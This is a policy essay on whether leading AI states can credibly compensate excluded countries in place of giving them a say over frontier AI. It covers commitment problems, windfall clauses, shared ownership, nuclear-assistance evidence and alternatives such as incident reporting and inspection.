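Suppose that a model would earn $60 billion in the year before a newer one replaces it, a quarter of it from the coalition's market. Losing that market would cost the company $15 billion, as much as three months of sales. The company should therefore accept a delay of less than three months, if the coalition demands the same of its competitors and the delay has no other costs. A coalition that accounted for only 5% of sales could ask for a delay of less than three weeks.

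The US government could retaliate with tariffs or by cutting off other AI services, and LaForge and Orr expect agreement among the middle powers to be difficult. Each member would also be tempted to let its own companies use the new model while its partners waited.

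## Whether promises of compensation can be trusted

If an excluded state accepts money instead of a vote, the payments come later, and the leading state will decide each year whether to continue them. By then the excluded state may have no way to make it pay. This is a commitment problem, because both sides might prefer a lasting deal but can foresee that one of them will later gain by breaking it. Even if a president sincerely promises other countries a tenth of his country's AI profits, his successor will face voters who would rather keep the money.

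### Bargains between states

War is destructive, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why rational states sometimes fight anyway. One is that they hide their strength and resolve from each other. The other is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep to a settlement, even if they know everything about each other.

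For example, suppose two states dispute a territory that is worth 1 a year. Both value each year at 95% of the year before, so holding the territory forever is worth 20. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and fighting would reduce each state's payoff by 1. An even split is worth 10 to each and a war only 9, so both prefer the split. But next year one state will be strong enough to win 90% of the time. It can then leave its rival only what the rival could expect from fighting, which is 10% of 20, minus 1, or 1. Even if the rising state gives up the whole territory this year, the declining state gets 1 now and the equivalent of 0.95 later, a total of 1.95, so it does better by attacking now, which is worth 9.

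In Fearon's notation, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight of the next period. The left side here is 0.355 and the right side 0.0025. The declining state need not fear a later attack, because the peace it would have to accept is bad enough. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more.

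Powell (2006) traces the different commitment problems Fearon describes to large, rapid shifts in power. Advanced AI could cause such a shift, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that this creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Most excluded states are too weak to attack the leader, so they would have to accept the terms it later offers.

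In classical European diplomacy, "compensation" meant that a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. Fearon interprets this as a way to remove the rivals' reason for a preventive war. Compensation in this older sense was more reassuring because it gave rivals a source of power, which the safety objection would deny to excluded states.

### Why elites extended the vote

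A similar problem arises within countries. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why nineteenth-century elites let poorer people vote, although the new voters would probably tax them. In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years. The elite can buy them off in those years but will stop paying when the threat has passed. If the poor can vote, they can set taxes in the other years too.

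The model's equations imply that payments made only under threat are worth a fraction 1 − δ + δq of permanent redistribution, where q is the chance that the poor can threaten a revolution in any given year and δ is the annual discount factor. With δ at 0.95, that is about 15% if the threat returns one year in ten, and 81% if it returns eight years in ten. An elite that is nearly always under threat can therefore make believable promises and keep its monopoly on power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without extending the franchise.

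As evidence from Britain, Acemoglu and Robinson cite Earl Grey, the prime minister, who told parliament in 1831 that his reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, although the First World War presumably contributed. They accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class also helped to extend the vote, but they consider the threat of revolution the main cause in the countries they studied.

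The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson the economics prize, writes that a ruler's promise of reform is often not credible because he would gain by breaking it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) add that political institutions also regulate who will have power in the future. A vote is therefore worth more than the payment it secures this year.

The analogy with AI has several weaknesses. British workers could riot in London, but Kenyan citizens cannot threaten an American or Chinese government in the same way. On this theory, the leaders would have little reason to offer Kenya a vote. British voters also gained power over taxes, while a council that votes on releases would have no direct power over AI companies' profits.

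In the model, giving the vote to only some of the poor does not work as a commitment unless the poor become the majority of voters. Likewise, giving excluded states a few seats on a council would guarantee them nothing if the leader could always outvote them. They would need enough votes to block something the leader wants.

Finally, the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848 but restricted it in 1850, disenfranchising 2.8 million men, and had a coup in 1851.

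### A leader who can stop paying

A simple model shows when a promise of compensation holds. Its numbers are illustrative. A leading state has promised the others T a year. If it stops, they can impose a loss of L a year on it from the following year, for example by withholding chip-making machines or closing their markets. Stopping saves the leader T/(1 − δ) in total and costs it δL/(1 − δ), so it keeps paying only if

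T ≤ δL

Suppose T is 100 and δ is 0.95. If L is 150, the right side is 142.5 and the leader keeps its promise. If L is 60, the right side is 57 and the leader does better by not paying the full amount. It would still pay up to 57, so the others might get a smaller payment instead of none. An impatient leader may also break its promise. Even with L at 150, it stops paying if δ is below two thirds, as it might be for a government that expects to lose the next election.

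A decisive lead in AI would push L towards zero. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments can hurt the leader today because the leader depends on machines from ASML and chips from TSMC. That threat would fade if the leader's AI systems helped it build replacements. Better cyber defences would make retaliation harder, and a booming home economy would make foreign markets less important. If L started at 150 and fell by 10% a year, the leader would make three payments and skip the fourth. That would be a bad deal for an excluded state that had given up its own AI programme in return for permanent payments.

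L might fall more slowly than this, because chip plants take years to build and a leader that breaks one promise may find it harder to make other deals. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) suggests that elites may give others secure property even without a threat of revolution, because people invest more if nobody can take the proceeds. A leader that needs foreign capital or electricity has a similar reason to keep its word while the need lasts.

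Decision rights can keep L, the leader's loss from breaking its promise, above T, the payment it promised, even as the leader grows richer. Suppose AI profits are 1,000 a year and the leader has promised a tenth of them to the others, who can withhold consent to new releases and so cost the leader 15% of its profits. T is then 100 and L is 150. If profits grow tenfold, T rises to 1,000 and L to 1,500, so the leader still loses more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. An embargo that cost the leader a fixed 150 would then be far too weak to deter it from withholding the 1,000.

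If states use a vote on safety to enforce promises of compensation, they might refuse a safe model because a payment was late, or approve a dangerous one because the payment had arrived. A treaty could reduce this danger by separating the two matters. For example, the council could vote only on safety, while an arbitration panel could suspend new commercial releases if it found that the leader had stopped paying.

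### Binding the leader without a vote

Other devices might make a promise believable without giving excluded states a vote on AI. Each of them leaves somebody able to cancel the promise:

| Device | Who could cancel it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | the government whose banks hold the money | by freezing the account |
| Assets in escrow | the custodian, or the state where it is based | by returning or seizing the deposit |
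| Treaty | the leader's legislature | by passing a later law |
| Windfall clause | the company that signed it | by shifting profits elsewhere, or refusing to pay |
| Shares owned abroad | the host government, or the controlling shareholders | by a special tax or freeze, or by issuing new shares |

Payment in advance is the hardest to undo once the receiver has spent the money on power stations or hospitals. But with δ at 0.95, the leader would have to pay 2,000 at once to replace 100 a year forever, before it had earned the profits it was sharing. It would also have to trust the receiver not to take the money and start an AI programme anyway. Money the receiver saves is less secure. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

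A deposit held in escrow, which the leader forfeits if it stops paying, can make up for a low L. When T is 100 and L is 60, a deposit of about 905, or nine years of payments, is enough. If L is zero, it must be about 2,105, which is more than the promised payments are worth. A deposit in dollars may also become trivial to a leader whose economy has grown tenfold, and shares in the AI companies would keep pace with that growth better.

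Treaties are weaker in American law than they may look, because Congress can override a treaty with a later statute and leave the other party without a remedy in US courts (Bostrom 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*). The Treaty of Fort Laramie guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux in 1868, but the US army seized them in 1876–77, after the discovery of gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the seizure was illegal and awarded the Sioux about $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land, and the fund has grown to an estimated $2 billion.

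### The windfall clause

A company could also make the promise itself. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit early to donating part of any extremely large profits. The amount depends on annual profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. Under the paper's preliminary brackets, a company would donate none of its profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

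In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. Even a very successful company could owe much less. If it earned $500 billion when world product was $120 trillion, roughly the present level, it would owe $3.8 billion, or less than 1% of its profits.

The best time to sign is before anyone expects the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1% chance that the company ever earns such profits, and calculate an expected present cost of about $650 million, only some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They argue that American law should allow the commitment because courts judge such decisions by what directors knew at the time. But a company's willingness to sign when it will probably never have to pay is weak evidence of what it will do when it owes $488 billion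 a year.

O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worry that a company might use contractual loopholes or clever accounting to avoid paying, or simply refuse to pay. Careful drafting and monitoring could help with the loopholes, but they doubt that the clause alone could stop a company from intentionally ignoring it. Governments could tax the windfall instead, which might be better overall, but the clause could send money across borders, which most taxes don't do. The clause would also need only the companies' agreement, while a large tax reform needs a political majority.

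### Shares in the companies

Bostrom would let people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Foreign shareholders would have a claim on the profits, and rival states might feel less pressure to race or to sabotage the leader. He suggests a possible limit of perhaps 20% for any single country. He argues that the United States protects property rights better than treaty rights, because the Constitution requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property. Foreign owners can also sue in American courts.

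In the model, wide ownership raises L by giving influential people inside the leading country something to lose. A government that confiscated the company would hurt its own pension funds and donors. Wide ownership protects foreigners much less against a measure aimed only at them. Bostrom acknowledges that the US government has frozen or seized foreign owners' assets during security crises. The directive of June 2026 also treated foreign nationals differently from Americans, although it concerned access to models, not property.

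The host government could also leave the shares alone and tax away most of the profits. Bostrom wants it to promise not to do so, preferably in laws and treaties, but this still depends on the government keeping its word. He also suggests placing data centres in several countries, so that other governments could seize them if the United States broke its word. That is a stronger guarantee, but it gives those governments power over the technology as well as a share of the profits.

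Most shares carry votes, so they are not purely compensation. But voting rights can be very unequal. In Bostrom's illustration, shares carry one, ten or 1,000 votes. If the founders held 1% of the shares with 1,000 votes each and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. They could reinvest all the profits and pay no dividends. Bostrom also concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, though he thinks they would have even less under a nationalised American project.

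### Two promises that companies revised

In 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, created a company that could take investment but limited investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit, whose mission was to benefit humanity. A restructuring completed in October 2025 removed the limits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake then worth about $130 billion, or about 26% of the company, and a right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

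Sam Altman said in May 2025 that the cap made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not when there were many. OpenAI also needed enormous sums from investors, who wanted ordinary shares. If OpenAI is only moderately successful, the foundation may be better off without the cap, because profits might never have reached the limits. The change matters most if profits are extremely high, which is the case the cap was designed for. The foundation would once have received all of an extra trillion dollars above all the limits, but would now get about $260 billion, not counting any extra shares it receives.

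Anthropic's promise concerned safety instead of money. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it withdrew that unconditional pledge, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. This argument is serious, and it shows that a promise can fail without any change in L. Competition made the pledge harder to keep, which corresponds to a rise in T.

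Both companies announced their changes and gave reasons that many people found persuasive, but the people the promises were meant to protect had no right to refuse the changes. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal power over OpenAI's restructuring, and after talks with them the company dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but no one with comparable power defended the profit cap.

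States have had similar trouble with promises from other states. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, write that when researchers in richer countries used poorer countries' genetic resources, for example to develop products against pandemics, the poorer countries usually failed to get a share of the benefits. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries with bargaining power could demand better terms for AI. Their main candidate is India, which was then OpenAI's second-largest market.

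### Whether votes would bind any better

A sceptic can reply that whoever holds the machines can ignore votes too. If a council refuses to approve a model, the leader can release it anyway, and the other members may be as helpless as if it had stopped paying them compensation. Britain's wartime veto over the American use of atomic bombs lasted only until January 1948. American senators had learned of the veto and wanted it ended, and Britain, which needed American aid, gave it up.

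The reply is right that a vote is also a kind of promise, but a vote can help even if the leader might ignore it. Suppose that the others can impose a loss of 60 by other means, and that withheld consent would cost the leader another 150 if it respected the vote. If the compensation T is 100, the promise to pay it holds as long as the leader thinks there is at least about a 30% chance that it would have to respect the vote. If the others have no other means of pressure, that chance has to be at least about 70%.

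Several things could raise that chance. A government can disguise a missed payment as an accounting dispute, but everyone would notice the release of a model that the council had refused. If the leader's own law required the council's consent, the leader could break its promise only if its courts, company directors and engineers went along. The attorneys general could influence OpenAI without controlling any of its computers because they had the backing of a legal system. Shared keys and switches would add a physical obstacle to a breach.

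All of these protections are easiest to obtain while the leader still needs something from other states. The Netherlands and Taiwan could ask for them now in return for supplying chipmaking machines and chips. Portugal or Kenya would probably have to bargain as part of a larger group, and would need to do so while the leader still depends on that group's markets and suppliers.

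## Whether compensation can replace a say

Even if the leading states overcome the commitment problem and pay every instalment on time, an excluded state could still have three complaints: it loses material benefits, it faces risks it never accepted, and others rule over it. Compensation might resolve one of these without resolving the others.

The Marshallese had all three complaints. The United States administered the Marshall Islands for the United Nations and tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. Families lost their land on Bikini and Enewetak, and fallout from a 1954 test made people on Rongelap ill. The Marshallese petitioned the UN that year to stop the tests, but they continued for four more years. In 1986 the US government agreed to pay $150 million as a full settlement. The tribunal that heard the islanders' claims awarded more than $2 billion, but the money ran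 out and most of the awards remain unpaid. A bigger fund would have covered the land claims and medical bills, but it could not have given the islanders the halt to testing they asked for in 1954.

### Lost benefits

Compensation works best for lost benefits. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. They kept the design secret for more than three generations, while mothers and babies it could have saved died. Those mothers needed a doctor with forceps, and could have had one without a vote in the family business.

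Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from technologies as important as advanced AI may become. They distinguish this entitlement from a right to a say in how the technology is governed and from a claim to protection against its risks, though they think those are probably justified too.

If they are right, a leading state can't count benefits it already owed to others as compensation for excluding them from its decisions. It would have to offer that compensation on top. How much it already owes is open to argument, however. One of the paper's five arguments rests on human rights, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that this argument loses force once people's basic needs are met, so Malawi could use it to claim much more than Portugal could.

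### Risks that nobody can pay for afterwards

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why people should not be free to do anything to others, provided they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off. One of his answers is that this would make people afraid. If anyone were allowed to break your arm provided they compensated you, you would fear it even if it never happened, and nobody would owe you compensation for that fear.

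Another answer is that compensation leaves the net gain with the developer. Suppose that a release is worth $50 billion to its developer and that the risk costs other states $10 billion. Full compensation gives those states $10 billion, and the developer keeps the net gain of $40 billion. If the states could refuse the release, they could bargain for anything between $10 billion and $50 billion, and an even split of the $40 billion gain would bring them $30 billion. A right to refuse can therefore be worth more than a right to compensation, even to a state that cares only about money.

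Nozick did not want to forbid every risky act, since almost everything people do carries some risk to others. Under his best-known principle, a society that does forbid someone to take a risk should compensate them for the disadvantage. If it bars a man with epilepsy from driving, although he might never have hurt anyone, it might pay for his taxis. The principle applies quite well to a state that has to give up its own frontier programme for everyone else's safety, and such a state deserves compensation. It does not cover a state exposed to the risks of someone else's programme, which is in the position of a pedestrian.

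Money can often compensate bystanders harmed by AI. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital in Lisbon, the developer can pay for the repairs and the cancelled operations. But the hospital has to know whom to claim from. Australia learned of the June 2026 intrusion only in September, and until then it could hardly have claimed anything from OpenAI. So even a scheme that offered compensation but no say would need a duty to report incidents.

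Nobody can be compensated after extinction. Nor could a government pay compensation after a permanent loss of control over AI, because it would no longer control any money. The alternative is to pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Economists estimate the price of small risks from evidence such as the extra wages in dangerous jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that people would accept $1,000 for an additional one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, so each of eight billion people would be due $3,800, or about $30 trillion altogether. The AI experts' estimate of 3% would raise the total to $240 trillion, twice what the world produces in a year.

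Charging for risk is attractive because a developer who made its system safer would owe less. But the charge would be only as accurate as the risk estimate, and a developer that supplied the estimate would in effect set its own charge. The states receiving the money would need inspectors to check the estimate, and inspection is already one level of decision rights. The scheme would also pay only people alive now, although extinction would deprive all later generations as well.

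### Being ruled by others

The complaint about being ruled often rests on the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, pointed out that nobody can apply this principle by looking at who was affected in the end, because that depends on what the voters decided, and so on who the voters were. If a council refuses to release a dangerous model, Portugal suffers no harm, but that doesn't mean it had no claim to take part. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for most important questions means nearly everyone in the world.

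Nozick thought that being affected by a decision does not give people a right to a say in it. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer will deeply affect all four lives, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. The example is a good objection to the simple principle that everyone affected should have a say. But the rejected suitors lose only something that was never theirs, whereas a frontier system may endanger people who wanted nothing from its developer. Nozick himself did not think people could impose any risk they liked on others.

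The principle also leaves open how much say each party should have. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) propose giving people power in proportion to their stake in a decision. If the decision were about the price of an AI subscription, most of the power would go to the company and its customers. If it carried a risk of extinction, everyone's life would be at stake, so a farmer in Malawi would have as much say as a shareholder in California.

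The republican tradition in political philosophy offers a more direct explanation of why payment might not replace a say. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defines domination as the power to interfere in someone's choices at will, without having to answer to that person. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but he is still dominated because the master could change his mind. By the same reasoning, a generous AI power would still dominate the states it paid if it never had to answer to them.

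Compensation can even deepen this dependence. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the research centre GovAI, that a leading state could use shared benefits to extract concessions. It could also require the receiving country to use only cloud services from the leading state's companies, or forbid it to develop competing models. In June 2026, a health ministry whose clinics relied on a donated American model could have lost access to it within hours.

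Yet a small vote does little to end domination. Under Forethought's plan, Portugal might have 0.03% of the votes, and the United States could ignore it in every decision. Pettit stresses people's ability to contest a decision by demanding reasons and taking the matter to someone independent. A state with a right to be told about decisions, to object and to get an answer may be less dominated than one with a tiny vote. Money can also help a little if a state can spend it on a second supplier.

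### What a poor state might prefer

The strongest argument for compensation is that many governments might choose it. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, according to Dennis and colleagues, and in 2023 only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online. A finance minister there could reasonably prefer power stations to a say in international decisions about frontier AI.

A rough calculation supports her. If 193 states decide by simple majority, and each state other than hers is equally likely to vote either way, her country's vote decides the outcome about 6% of the time. If each of the others has a 60% chance of voting yes, the figure falls to about 1 in 900. In that second case, if a wrong decision would cost her country $10 billion, its vote is worth about $11 million, and any larger payment for giving it up looks like a good bargain.

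But 96 other ministers can make the same calculation, so a buyer who approached them separately could get a majority for little more than $1 billion. A wrong decision would then cost those 97 countries $970 billion in total, making the sales terrible for them collectively even though each was sensible on its own. States that want to trade their votes for money would do better to bargain as a group.

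Another argument for letting compensation replace a say is that it respects people's choices. People accept dangerous jobs for higher pay, and towns accept waste dumps in return for new schools. If Kenya's parliament knew the risks and agreed to leave decisions about frontier AI to others for $2 billion a year, a foreign philosopher who insisted that Kenya needed a vote would be overriding that choice.

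This argument is strong, but its users tend to overlook that buying states' consent gives those states a say. Kenya, for example, can sell its consent only if it is free to refuse. Because a frontier system can endanger everyone, Tanzania would have to consent separately. If every state must agree to its price before the leaders may proceed, every state has a veto, which is what the safety objection is meant to prevent. The leaders could avoid this by letting a majority accept the terms for everyone, but then the excluded states would be voting. If the leaders pay these states without asking them, the payment may still be fair, but the states have not consented.

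In 1988 foreign companies offered Guinea-Bissau about $600 million, several times its annual national income, to take toxic waste. The government withdrew from the deal after protests. The Basel Convention, adopted the next year, forbids such shipments unless the importing government consents in writing. Many poorer countries considered even this too weak, because a desperate or corrupt government may consent to almost anything. An amendment that took effect in 2019 bans the export of hazardous waste from rich countries to poorer ones, even if the importing government consents.

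### Resources, access and money

So far compensation has meant money, but much of what the leading states offer is technology. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three forms of benefit sharing, which carry quite different dangers.

| Form | Examples | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Development resources | computing power, training for engineers, data, details of training methods | misuse, more racing, possibly slower progress among the leaders |
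| Access to AI systems | subsidised subscriptions, lower prices in poor countries, open models | misuse, the spread of capabilities, lack of electricity and internet |
| Money | a share of profits or taxes, a global fund, dividends from AI companies | shareholders' objections, disputes over who should receive it |

Resources do the most for a state's independence because they are closest to what it needs to build its own systems. They are also the most dangerous to share. Dennis and colleagues note that malicious groups could use them to develop harmful applications. Shared technology might also bring a lagging state close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. Sharing only one resource limits both the danger and the benefit, since chips are often of little use without engineers, as are engineers without data.

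Access is safer if the model stays on the company's computers, but even ordinary access can be expensive. At early 2025 prices, a month of moderate use of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $18, or 17% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, so subsidies may be unnecessary.

Money gives the recipient the most freedom and carries the least technical risk, though a government can still spend it on AI. At 2025 prices, $100 million would have bought about 3,200 advanced chips. But the government would still need a willing seller, and export controls can block the sale without blocking the payment. However, Clare, Manning and Dennis say in their summary of the report that money may not address concerns about self-determination and participation in AI development.

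The safety objection therefore also applies to compensation offered in place of a vote. A state can vote on a release without gaining access to a system or the means to build one, but compensation in kind provides one or the other. Someone who would refuse Kenya a vote for fear of diffusion, but offer it chips, engineers and an open model instead, has chosen the more dangerous option. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) responds to this tension by making the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of three pillars of benefit sharing, alongside redistribution and technology transfer.

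### What nuclear assistance spread

Governments have tried this kind of bargain before. The United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology from 1953 under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. The non-proliferation treaty later included a promise of help with peaceful uses for states that renounced nuclear weapons. Political scientists have since tried to test whether the help spread those weapons.

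Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) draws on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that had received more of this cooperation were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann reasons that civilian help makes a bomb cheaper to attempt, so a government that would never have started from nothing may be tempted in a crisis. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examines technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the most widely available source of nuclear help to the agency's members. It found that aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes producing and reprocessing reactor fuel, was also linked to the pursuit of weapons.

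Miller (2017) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether the country had a nuclear power reactor and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons.

| Situation of the country | Chance of starting a weapons programme that year | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 592 |
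| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |
| Neither | 0.20% | 5,418 |

Countries with operating reactors were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme. When reactors under construction are also counted, the risk is about two and a half times as high, though a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in ten. There were only about 15 new weapons programmes, just one of them in a country with an operating reactor, so a single case can change the results. When Miller adjusted the broader measure for wealth and industry, the odds were 1.4 times as high with an energy programme, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The odds were about seven times as high for countries with more industrial capacity.

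He agrees that reactors give a country skills and materials for a bomb, but thinks this is offset because foreign intelligence services watch countries that buy reactors, and those countries have more to lose from sanctions. At the time, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation may often hamper weapons work in developing countries.

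The results conflict less than they seem to. Miller studied power reactors, while Fuhrmann studied many kinds of cooperation agreements. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a reactor. Both findings could be true if training and research spread the ability to make weapons while dependence on imported fuel restrains countries from using it. The figures also can't fully rule out that some governments sought civilian help because they already wanted a bomb.

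A model that runs on the supplier's computers is the closest AI equivalent to imported reactor fuel, and Miller's restraints would probably work there. They would not work for model weights, which are more like a fuel plant that nobody can take back. His findings therefore offer some support for sharing hosted access, but very little for sharing weights or training methods.

These researchers all measured the effects of technology and assistance, and none tested whether giving countries votes spreads nuclear weapons. Every member of the International Atomic Energy Agency has one vote in its General Conference, but Pakistan's vote there is unlikely to explain how it got its centrifuges.

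### Whether compensation is the only feasible answer

Some defenders of the safety objection concede most of this but reply that a real say for excluded states would be either unsafe or politically impossible, so compensation is the only feasible answer. That conclusion follows only if a say means a veto, a seat at every release decision, or a copy of the technology, and only if compensation is feasible.

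That second assumption is doubtful. Rich countries have long had a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. The US government closed its main aid agency in 2025. Wiaterek and Snoeij add that the UN called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, yet most poorer countries remain far behind in space. A government that calls a duty to report accidents unrealistic, but promises a tenth of its AI profits to foreigners, is wrong about which is more feasible.

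Notice of incidents is the easiest alternative. In September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to report a nuclear accident without delay to any country it might physically affect. Both the United States and the Soviet Union signed it during the Cold War. The American and Chinese governments have already agreed on a channel between them for AI incidents. Describing an unrepaired flaw could help attackers, but the sender can warn others at once and give the details after the repair. Getting companies to report embarrassing incidents promptly is politically harder.

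Inspection is partly feasible because American companies already admit some outside testers, and a few inspectors on a company's premises add little risk of a leak. The US government would probably refuse inspectors from China or Russia, but it might find it harder to object if a company accepted a jointly chosen team as a condition of selling in Europe, India and Japan. Smaller states could then read the team's findings without sending their own inspectors.

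Governments already have limited rights to stop AI services within their own borders. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. Nobody had to give Italy any technology for this, and no other country lost the service. But this right would not stop a model that attacks Italy from abroad. For that, Italy would need the power to suspend a system in another country, perhaps for 72 hours and only jointly with several other states. These limits would make the power fairly safe, since a mistaken or hostile suspension would soon lapse, but the US government is very unlikely to accept it now. A duty to answer a foreign government's pause request within a day, giving reasons, would be weaker but easier to obtain.

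States could also vote on the rules for releases instead of on each release. They might decide which dangerous abilities developers must test for, and what result should keep a model off the market. Such votes can take months without slowing the response to any emergency. Civil aviation works in a similar way. The 36-country council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and a country that can't or won't comply with one must notify the organisation. Countries that have never built an airliner take part without receiving Boeing's designs.

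Hostile or careless governments could use these votes to weaken the rules. But if the rules are only minimum standards, the United States or any other country can set stricter ones at home, so a bad vote would not make it less safe than it is today. States without AI companies could also vote for standards that no developer could meet. A two-thirds requirement and a right to opt out both make this harder, though the opt-out also lets the leading states ignore a good rule. The twenty countries and the European Union that signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI could begin without the United States and China. Until those two joined, the rules would bind developers only in the markets of the countries that had adopted them.
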